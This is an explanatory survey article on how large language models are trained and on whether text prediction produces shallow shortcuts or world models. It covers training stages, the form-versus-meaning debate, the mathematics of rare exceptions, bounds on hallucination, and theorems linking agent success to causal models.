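# Text prediction and shallow learning in large language models: causes, evidence and the effect of human feedback

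## How language models are trained and what shallow learning means

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. To write a reply, the system picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. Developers first train these models only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote for one another, and most of their knowledge comes from this stage. Researchers have argued since about 2020 over whether this is knowledge of the things people write about or only of patterns in their writing.

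### From web text to a chat assistant

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The splits don't always follow meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", while the older GPT-3 encodes 940 as one token and 941 as two. The paper attributes much of the trouble models have had with long sums to this inconsistency.

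Most training text comes from the web. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) puts the training text of GPT-3 at 570 gigabytes or more, most of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Before using such an archive, developers filter out duplicates, spam and pages with too many obscene words, and they add books, encyclopedias, academic articles and computer code. The filters select pages by their appearance and source far more than by whether their claims are true. The paper also cites a count of 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in the training text of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3.

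Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses this collection. For the sentence "The cat is on the mat", the model receives "The cat is on the" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, "mat", and adjusts the weights slightly to make "mat" more probable. The weights start at random, so the first predictions are useless, but they become good over billions of such steps. Training reinforces anything that improves the prediction, regardless of why it helps. Grammar helps because a noun should follow, and so does knowing that cats lie on things. But having seen the phrase before helps most, because "mat" appears here due to rhyme and children's reading books, and knowledge of cats alone might well suggest "sofa" instead.

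Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has, as Millière and Buckner put it, no intrinsic preference for what is true, useful or inoffensive. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns the base model into an assistant.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts and the responses they want, then train the model to predict those responses token by token. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the loss as identical to that of pretraining, so only the text differs.

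In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses that the model wrote to one prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. A newer variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

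Reinforcement learning on checked results replaces the reward model with a rule that checks whether a number matches the known answer or a program passes its tests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes this training as two linked jobs, in which the model generates attempts and a trainer uses them to update the weights. Developers also discard prompts that the model solves too often, because when every attempt succeeds, the trainer has no differences in reward to learn from.

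*Olmo 3* (2025), the published recipe for an open family of models, follows these stages in order, with two shorter rounds of base training between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 45 billion for the post-training of the family, a ratio of about 130 to one. But token counts are a poor guide to how much a stage changes behaviour. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter.

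### Surface regularities, shortcuts and world models

The familiarity of "on the mat" is a surface regularity, meaning a pattern in wording, format or word frequency rather than in what the text is about. A model can often predict well from surface regularities, but relying on one becomes a problem when it only happens to coincide with the right answer.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this failure its standard description in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape. They also describe a system that detected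 pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. In language, Google's model BERT beat chance at picking the right line of argument by looking for the word "not".

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on fresh data from the same source, but fails on data where the coincidental correlation is missing. A test drawn from the same source as the training data therefore cannot expose a shortcut, however large the test is. A rule also counts as a shortcut only relative to what someone wanted the network to learn, and nothing in those pictures indicated that it should use shape rather than position. Geirhos and colleagues add that bigger datasets seldom remove the opportunity for shortcuts.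 But they were writing in 2020, mostly about images, and trillions of tokens of varied text may rule out many coincidental correlations that remain in a smaller collection.

The idea of shallow learning applies less directly to text prediction than to image classification, where each image has an intended answer. A base model is trained only to match its text, which includes stock phrases, so predicting "mat" after "the cat sat on the" is not a mistake. "Mat" becomes a mistake when a person asks where cats usually sleep and takes the reply as information about cats.

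Brittleness is the visible sign of shallow learning. A model is brittle if its accuracy or behaviour changes a lot when a detail that should not matter is altered, such as a name in a word problem, or if its answer stays the same when a detail that should matter is altered, such as a number in the same problem.

Shallow learning is usually contrasted with learning a world model. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) traces the term's use in machine learning to a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber, and people have used it loosely since. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn, a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a testable definition, which can be illustrated with a robot vacuum cleaner that has a camera. The robot's network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, can recover the robot's position on a floor plan from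 the network's internal activity, and the network uses that position to steer. The same function must also be unable to recover the position directly from the input, since otherwise the network has done nothing to extract it. Accurate prediction alone is not enough, because a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the list models the game.

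Their definition requires only a representation of the current state. A stronger definition, which is more useful for judging language models, also requires a representation of how the state changes, in a form that can be used for tasks other than the training task.

### The dispute over form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text prediction alone. They call the marks on the page form, and define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system given only form has no evidence from which to learn that relation.

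In their famous thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict one islander's replies very well. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. Small talk goes smoothly, but when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, can only reply with a phrase that was well received before. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help her.

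In a second example, a model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without ever seeing a program's input and output, and is then asked to run one. Bender and Koller hold that the form of the code does not include how to execute it, and that more code would not help. They concede that models trained on form learn "some reflection of meaning" that is useful in practice. They also concede that real code contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a suitably equipped learner could use these as partial grounding.

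A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this position its slogan by calling a language model a "stochastic parrot". They wrote that it stitches together linguistic forms according to how they combine, "without any reference to meaning", and that its text is not grounded in any model of the world. The octopus argument does not establish the second claim. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that, on Bender and Koller's definition, a translation system could have a rich internal model of the world and consult it for every sentence, yet still lack meaning if the model came from text alone. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network contains a world model.

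Others argued that good prediction forces a model to represent whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. He reasoned that people's thoughts, feelings and circumstances shape what they write, so a model that captures the statistics of text must eventually capture those too. A small early example dates from 2017, when researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Li and colleagues count this as a miniature world model of the writer's state of mind, though they mention a later paper that questioned the unit's role in the prediction.

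Sutskever's argument depends on the word "well". The argument describes where prediction leads in the limit, and a model can make much of the progress toward that limit by simpler means. Sutskever does not seem to think that current training has reached it. In a second interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

More recently, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) responded to the octopus thought experiment with the finding that networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images arrange their concepts so similarly that a simple linear transformation lines the two up. This is good evidence that text carries much of the structure of the things it describes. But finding the transformation requires images, which the octopus does not have.

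### Three claims that need separating

Much of the quarrel runs together the claims that a model learned from statistics, that it uses shallow statistics, and that it understands nothing.

It is undisputed that language models learn from statistics, but the statistics of text include deep patterns as well as shallow ones. In a written record of chess games, for example, the next move depends on the position, so a model that tracked the position would predict better than one that counted popular moves. Knowing that a model learned from statistics doesn't tell us which of these it does. Millière and Buckner use the term Redescription Fallacy for the mistake of assuming that such a description rules out deeper abilities. One might as well say that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) also accepts that a next-word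 predictor could, at least in principle, use meaning. What a finished product can do also depends on more than its training objective. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

A model that relies on a shortcut for one class of questions does not necessarily lack all understanding. It may handle another class properly, much as a student guesses at one exam question and works out another. "Understanding" also has several meanings. Lin separates functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential kind that people have, and credits current models with a good deal of the functional kind in bounded domains. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) had already accepted that a text-trained model could not recognise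 an actual bear, but held that it could in principle master language much as a human user does. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard, Portelance and colleagues (2021) knew of no decisive reason to think that future models could never understand language, but did not find it obvious that they would.

A model that clearly understands something in the functional sense may still use a shortcut to answer a particular question, so it is also a mistake to assume that a model with such understanding always uses it.

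### Knowledge tied to consequences

The octopus cannot see, and it also never gets to try something and observe the result. Knowledge is tied to consequences when the learner acts or answers, the world or a checker responds, and the response changes the learner. A text corpus describes many consequences, in accident reports, laboratory notes and forum posts from people whose repairs failed, but it does not respond to the learner. If a web page recommends a useless fever remedy, pretraining penalises the model for failing to predict the remedy, and the remedy's failure to lower anyone's fever does not affect the penalty.

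Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, based a general objection on this point in an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in 2025. Sutton said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel replied that next-token prediction is itself a guess followed by a correction. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model ought to say, not what the world does in response. The correction is real, but it comes from a writer's words. If the writer honestly reported a result, those words carry second-hand information about the world, so a model's knowledge can be true even if the model never tested it. However, training had no independent way to distinguish such knowledge from a false claim like the fever remedy.

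The training stages differ on this point. Supervised fine-tuning corrects the model against another piece of writing. Human feedback responds to the model's own output, but it gives a person's opinion of that output, which reflects the outcome only as far as the person checked it. Reinforcement learning on checked results fits the definition, but only for results the checker can verify. Sutton would concede less. In the interview with Patel, he treated mathematics as a special case in which a system can have the goal of finding a proof and work out the consequences by computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

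Products that use tools fall in between. An assistant can run a program, read the error message and try again. Lin explains that the result goes into the next prompt while the weights stay fixed. The result therefore affects only the rest of that conversation.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result. Millière and Buckner sensibly start with the simpler explanation too. Their null hypothesis is that a language model works like Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up prepared replies, and they ask what evidence would rule this out.

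Mathematics can establish what a perfect predictor of a body of text would have to represent, and which questions no amount of text could settle. It cannot show what a particular network learned in a finite training run. Experiments that train models on games or artificial languages give more direct evidence, because researchers know the true rules and can check whether the model learned them. However, games and artificial languages are very different from web text, so the results may not apply to models trained on it.

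Researchers can check whether a model trained on ordinary text does better on facts and phrases that appear more often in its training data. Such a correlation suggests that the model depends on frequency but does not prove it, because common facts may be easier for other reasons. Altered test questions give firmer evidence about behaviour. If rewording a question changes the answer, the model was relying on the wording. A correct answer to an altered question proves less, because it rules out only the shortcuts that the alteration blocked. A paired test changes one relevant fact and credits the model only if its answer changes when it should. This blocks more shortcuts than a single question does.

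A model's behaviour cannot show whether it has a world model or a large enough lookup table, so some researchers examine the network's internal activity. They train a simple function, called a probe, to read a property from that activity, such as the position of a game piece. A successful probe shows that the information is present. This may mean little, since even plain counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear map of geography, as Li and colleagues note. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the internal representation and check that the output changes to match.

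Comparing a model before and after a training stage can show that the stage caused a behaviour, provided the developer releases both versions and little else differs between them. Records of real use show failures that no test designer thought of, and their consequences. They seldom identify the cause, and they rarely show how often the model was right.

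## What mathematics says about learning from text prediction

Pretraining lowers a single number, the cross-entropy loss. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives the loss for one prediction as

L = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

The sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary, q(i) is the probability the model gave to that token, and p(i) is the true probability. At each position, the training text contains only one next token, so p is 1 for that token and 0 for all the others, and the loss is −log q for the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gave it a probability of one thousandth, the loss is almost 10 bits. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text collection.

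### Frequent cues and rare exceptions

Suppose the collection contains many texts in which someone needs to get to a place nearby, and each text goes on to mention whether the person walked or drove. In 999 of every 1,000 the person walks. In the remaining one the person must drive, because the errand is to have the car washed, a case that real chatbots have got wrong. The average loss depends on how much of this a model has learned:

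| What the model has learned | Loss on a walking text | Loss on a driving text | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a coin flip) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Short distances go with walking | 0.0014 bits | 9.97 bits | 0.0114 bits |
| The same, and which errands need the car | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Learning the cue lowers cross-entropy by about 0.99 bits per text compared with a coin flip, and learning the exception lowers it by only another 0.011 bits. The model in the second row has achieved almost 99% of the possible reduction. Yet when the car needs washing, it gives walking a probability of 99.9% and is nearly always wrong. Cross-entropy weights a mistake by how often the situation comes up in text, not by how silly the mistake looks to a person or how much trouble it causes.

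Frequency also affects the order of learning, because training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. A minimal model might have one weight for the cue "nearby" and another for "this errand needs the car". When the model still gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the average push on the first weight is 0.999 − 0.5, or about 0.5 per text. The second weight gets a push of 0.5 in one text out of 1,000, an average of 0.0005 per text. The average push on the first weight is about a thousand times as strong, so the model learns the cue long before the exception.

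The cue alone is still not the best solution. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, which account for the exception. A model that relies only on the cue has not reached that minimum, and the practical question is whether training will bring it closer.

### What remains after the common patterns

Defenders of text prediction can reply that the imbalance changes during training. Once the minimal model gives walking a probability of 99.9%, the push on the cue weight falls to zero, because 999 small pushes in one direction cancel one large push in the other. The push on the exception weight has meanwhile doubled to about 0.001, and the exception is all that is left to learn from these texts. Learning a general rule also reduces prediction error more than learning a single exception, because small improvements add up across different kinds of text. For example,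 knowing that a car has to be present for someone to work on it helps predict texts about tyre changes and inspections as well as car washes.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea, proposing that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, learned in order of how often they are needed to predict the text. If a few chunks are very common and a long tail of others is rare, the average loss falls along a power law, the smooth curve that developers observe as they add data and parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the theory also assumes that the time needed to learn a task is inversely proportional to its frequency. On that assumption, the car-wash exception would take about a thousand times as long to learn as the walking cue. The same paper notes that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss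 falls during training, so the real delay may be shorter.

Measurements support the general picture. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) trained models on artificially sampled items of knowledge, some much more frequent than others, and found that the loss fell early in training for common items and later for rarer ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens of real text through more than 100 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stays high at first, drops over a short period and then levels off. The drop for a given token comes at about the same point in runs that start from different random weights, so the timing seems to depend on the text rather than on chance. The loss drops early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and these steps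 add up to the smooth overall loss curve.

A tiny improvement in average loss late in training can therefore come from a few tokens going from almost unpredictable to predictable, as when the loss on the driving texts falls from 9.97 bits to zero. The newsletter Interconnects concludes that the last few tokens a model gets wrong may determine whether it solves a hard problem.

Whether a model ever learns the rare rules depends on its size as well as on how long it trains. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple linear network that learns many tasks at once. Each task consists of several features, and a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much of the task the feature explains. A network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the highest utility, and it never retains the rest, even with unlimited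 data.

The researchers also explain how a larger network gets past this limit. A small network always has more to learn from the common tasks, so their updates overwrite whatever it learned from the last rare example. A larger network nearly finishes learning the common tasks, and their updates become weak. What it learned from one rare example then survives until the next one arrives, and the network can build on it.

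To check this on language models, Huang and colleagues trained five open OLMo models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. In one task, a model had to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens from examples that each compared two of them. These examples ranged in frequency from about a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the ordering when examples were rare. They also answered correctly for pairs missing from the training text, so they had learned the ordering rather than just memorizing the examples.

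This is good evidence that prediction can teach a rare rule, though the invented tasks were unusually clean. Each example was three tokens long, and the first two tokens fully determined the third. A model has to learn the car-wash rule from ordinary prose, where many other details could seem to explain why someone drove.

The reply also assumes that the remaining loss lies mostly in rare exceptions, which is only partly true. Some of it is unavoidable, because even a perfect model could not predict which of two suitable phrasings a writer will choose. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that 2,500 frequent words accounted for 71% of the loss in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and 72.5% in a 7-billion-parameter one, while overall loss fell from 2.35 nats in the smaller model to 2.12 in the larger (a nat is about 1.44 bits). These figures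 do not refute the reply, because the choice of frequent words such as "walked" and "drove" can depend on a rare rule. But a lower loss does not by itself show whether a model has learned more rare rules or predicts ordinary phrasing better.

### Facts that follow no rule

A model can in principle work out the car-wash exception from other texts because there is a reason for it, whereas a stranger's birthday is arbitrary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model that fits its text well must make plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, about such arbitrary facts, even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof compares producing true statements with recognising them.

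The plausible statements of a given kind form two sets, the valid statements V and the errors E, which contain |V| and |E| statements. The model gives each statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E, which is how often it would produce a falsehood when writing freely.

Next, imagine a quiz that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are true statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false statements picked at random from E. The model's own probabilities serve to answer the quiz. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, the answer is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". The share of wrong answers is err_iiv. The theorem states that

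err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training source.

For example, suppose the statements give the birthdays of 1,000 people, all of whom come up equally often. For 800 of them, a model puts all its probability on the correct date. For the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each true statement about the 800 people has a probability of 1/1,000, which is well above the threshold. Every statement about the other 200 has a probability of 1/365,000, which is just below it, so the quiz answer is "error" for the true dates as well as the false ones. The answers are therefore wrong for 200 of the 1,000 true statements and for none of the false ones.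 Since true statements make up half of the quiz, err_iiv is 0.1.

The second term, |V|/|E|, is 1/364, or about 0.003. The third is zero, because the 800 birthdays that pass the threshold make up 80% of both the model's output and the source. So the bound is 0.2 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because it writes about one of the other 200 people a fifth of the time and then picks a wrong date in 364 cases out of 365.

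The general proof starts from the fact that twice err_iiv equals the share of true statements that fall below the threshold plus the share of false statements that pass it. Each false statement that passes has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share that passes cannot exceed the total probability the model gives to those statements. The model must also put as much probability below the threshold as the source does, to within δ. True statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must fall on false statements.

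The bound matters only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training makes it small. δ measures calibration at one threshold, much like checking whether it rained on about as many days as a forecaster predicted. If the probabilities of all statements above the threshold are multiplied by some factor and the total is rescaled to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to that factor equals δ in size. So if δ is not zero, adjusting the factor slightly would lower the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. But a small δ does not make a model good, since a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero.

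A system can avoid these errors if it doesn't have to match the statistics of its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models and attribute its persistence after post-training largely to tests that reward guessing.

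#### Facts that appear once

Turning the bound into a prediction requires knowing how many facts a model has never seen. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of observations in a large sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of the mentions in fresh text will concern birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model assigns roughly that much probability to unseen birthdays, but it cannot identify the right dates, so nearly all of that probability goes to wrong ones. The facts that appear once are used to estimate how much is missing, but the model may well remember them correctly.

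Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that are the only one of their kind, |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the guaranteed error rate before subtracting δ is about 19%. With a million examples, the term in N grows to 0.12 and the guaranteed rate falls to about 8%. The common summary that 20% singletons imply at least about 20% errors therefore holds for large training sets. The researchers also describe a calibrated algorithm that errs at no more than about the singleton rate, so the bound could not be raised much.

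*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gave the first version of this result, which left out prompts and answers such as "I don't know". Its example was posts about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of these posts appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes.

These results assume that the training examples are independent draws from one source, that the source contains no falsehoods, and that there is only one way to write each answer. Real text breaks all three assumptions, but false sentences and varied wording would tend to raise the error rate, so the guarantee should still hold. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of all the others, which limits where it applies. A statement such as 572 < 120,523 follows from a rule that a model can learn from other examples,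 and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. They say the same of facts that the text repeats many times, including the titles of published articles. When models invent references, the cause must therefore be something else, perhaps a limited capacity to store so many titles.

Kalai and colleagues attribute mistakes about facts that follow regular patterns to poor models, and one of their examples shows shallow learning in a simple form. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike, and its error rate over the two is at least one half. A model that uses the whole sentence avoids this error,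 but even a better model will still make errors about birthdays it has not seen, as long as it stays calibrated and keeps answering.

A larger collection of training text leaves fewer facts unseen, but it does not by itself prevent falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the Kalai–Vempala bound weakens as the collection grows, and proves a different bound that does not. Whatever the size of the collection, a model produces falsehoods at a rate comparable to its innovation rate, which is the probability it gives to statements absent from the training text. Only a model that never says anything new avoids them entirely. The result applies only to statements whose truth the training text leaves open, so it does not cover new sums produced by a model that has learned to add.

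Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship experimentally. They started with very simple models that predict each entry in a film record, such as the director or the year, from the entry before it. They varied how often facts were repeated to control the share that appeared only once. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a rate below this share because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

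The researchers then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and again found more hallucination when more of the facts appeared only once in the training data. They also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making calibration worse. For the smallest model, a version of Google's T5, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%, apparently because the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and less often generated facts it was unsure of. Its accuracy when asked for particular facts stopped improving but did not fall.

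The experiment supports the theory's central trade-off, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in current chatbots. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality term by term, and they studied fine-tuning on artificial biographies instead of pretraining on web text. The results also varied with the type of network. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chat models, repetition early in training cut hallucination by only 8–10%, and repetition late in training increased it.

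### When the model has to act

A model that predicts its training text perfectly can still go wrong when people use its output as a decision. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens the right box.

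A model learns from records of the expert's games. The records list which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert knew where the prize was. Half of them read "box 1, prize" and half read "box 2, prize". The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and that the opened box always contains the prize, so it predicts experts as well as the records allow.

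When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box by its learned probabilities, say box 1. It adds this choice to the record and predicts what comes next. In every record where someone opened box 1, the prize was there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The model makes this error because it treats its own guess as an informed expert's choice. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

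In the notation of causal inference, the model computed P(prize | box 1), the chance of a prize given that someone opened box 1. This is 1, because the expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is. The model should have computed P(prize | do(box 1)), the chance of a prize if it opens box 1 itself. The "do" means that the choice carries no information about what came before it, so both locations keep their original probability of ½, and the chance of a prize is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

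The two calculations also differ after a wrong guess. If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the correct calculation places the prize in box 2. The other requires dividing zero by zero, because no expert ever found a frog. More records of the same kind would not help, because experts who know where the prize is never guess wrong and so never show what to do afterwards.

Much web text resembles the expert's records, because people who write down a date of birth have usually looked it up or already know it. The base model that had learned 800 birthdays has to guess the date for an unfamiliar person, but once the date is on the page, it looks like a date written by someone who knew it. The model may then build on it confidently in the sentences that follow. The imagined fast-food assistant that opens Ortega and colleagues' paper goes wrong in the same way. It tells a customer that cheeseburgers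 are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and returns to cheeseburgers when asked again.

The problem does not arise if the model can see whatever the expert saw, because the two calculations then agree. For example, a student can imitate a driver with little trouble if both can see the road. The calculations nearly agree when the available observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact indirectly. Ortega and colleagues show that when the expert knows more, training can correct the error by scoring the model's own actions against what the expert would have done. But this requires an expert who can respond during training, which a fixed text collection does not provide.

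The distinction between seeing and doing is part of a wider mathematical result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observations alone almost never settle every question about what would happen if someone intervened. For example, records might show that two things occur together but be equally consistent with either one causing the other.

### What success implies about a world model

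Two theorems from Google DeepMind go in the opposite direction, from successful action to knowledge of causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the first, which concerns an agent that makes a decision in an environment of connected variables. The agent's regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible one. If the regret stays small under a large range of changes to the environment, the agent's decisions contain an approximate causal model of that environment. Someone who observed enough of those decisions could work out which variables influence which, and how strongly.

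Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. The proof assumes that we can tell the agent about any mixture of changes and see what it decides. As the mixture varies, the best decision switches at some point from one option to another, and the strength of the causal links can be calculated from these switching points.

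The theorem does not imply that training produces such an agent. It applies only to agents that perform well under changes to every relevant variable, and only to decisions that do not alter the environment. An agent with some regret may miss weak causal links, and one that performs well under fewer changes may have learned only part of the model. Richens and Everitt also point out that, because an agent gets its decisions from its training data, the data must contain enough information to identify the causal structure. If the data do not show which of two variables causes the other, no training method can guarantee robustness.

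The second theorem, which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved, concerns goals with several steps. The environment moves between states, and each action leads to each possible next state with some probability P. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would (this δ is a failure rate and has nothing to do with calibration). From the agent's choices alone, one can then recover every probability P with an error of at most

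√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent two mutually exclusive goals and see which it pursues. For instance, it could choose between restarting a faulty machine at most six times in ten attempts and restarting it more than six times. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so changing the cut-off narrows down the probability of a restart.

If an agent has goals of up to 51 steps and a failure rate of 10%, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.105 for a transition that happens half of the time. For one that happens once in 1,000 times, the limit is about 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat the rare event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an imperfect agent need only learn the more common transitions. Even a world model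 that the theorem proves exists may therefore lack rare exceptions like the car-wash one.

The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly even though its choices carry no information about the probabilities. A base model has no goals of its own, so the theorem does not apply directly to pretraining. It applies to a finished system to the extent that the system reaches long goals in varied circumstances.

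The theorem's conditions seem less strict in practice than in theory. In a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. They could still recover fairly accurate probabilities from these agents, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to agents with less general abilities.

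The result shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the network represents that model in any particular place or uses it to plan.

### Experiments recorded in text

The results do not settle whether text can provide the causal information that robust action requires. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, has argued that a system trained only on observed data can learn only associations, whatever objective it optimises.

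One response appeals to the variety of text. People find causes by changing one circumstance at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Pietsch argues that language models do something similar when they compare vast numbers of contexts that share some words and differ in others. On this view, a detail is relevant if the next word changes along with it, and irrelevant otherwise. This may well explain how a model learns that the errand matters and the colour of the car does not. But variety helps only with circumstances that appear in the text and vary there. In the box game, the expert's knowledge of the prize never appears in the records and never varies, so comparing more records cannot reveal it.

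*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues instead that a passive learner might pick up specific causal facts from text and, more importantly, a general method for discovering new ones. Text is full of other people's experiments, and their results are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them.

They tested this with an agent that learned only by imitating recorded actions. Each recorded episode had five variables with a hidden causal structure. A demonstrator changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. In training, variable D never influenced variable E. The agent then acted for itself in new episodes where D was a key influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the influence and achieved close to the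 best possible reward. Its choices matched the ideal strategy better than they matched simpler ones, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value or following correlations.

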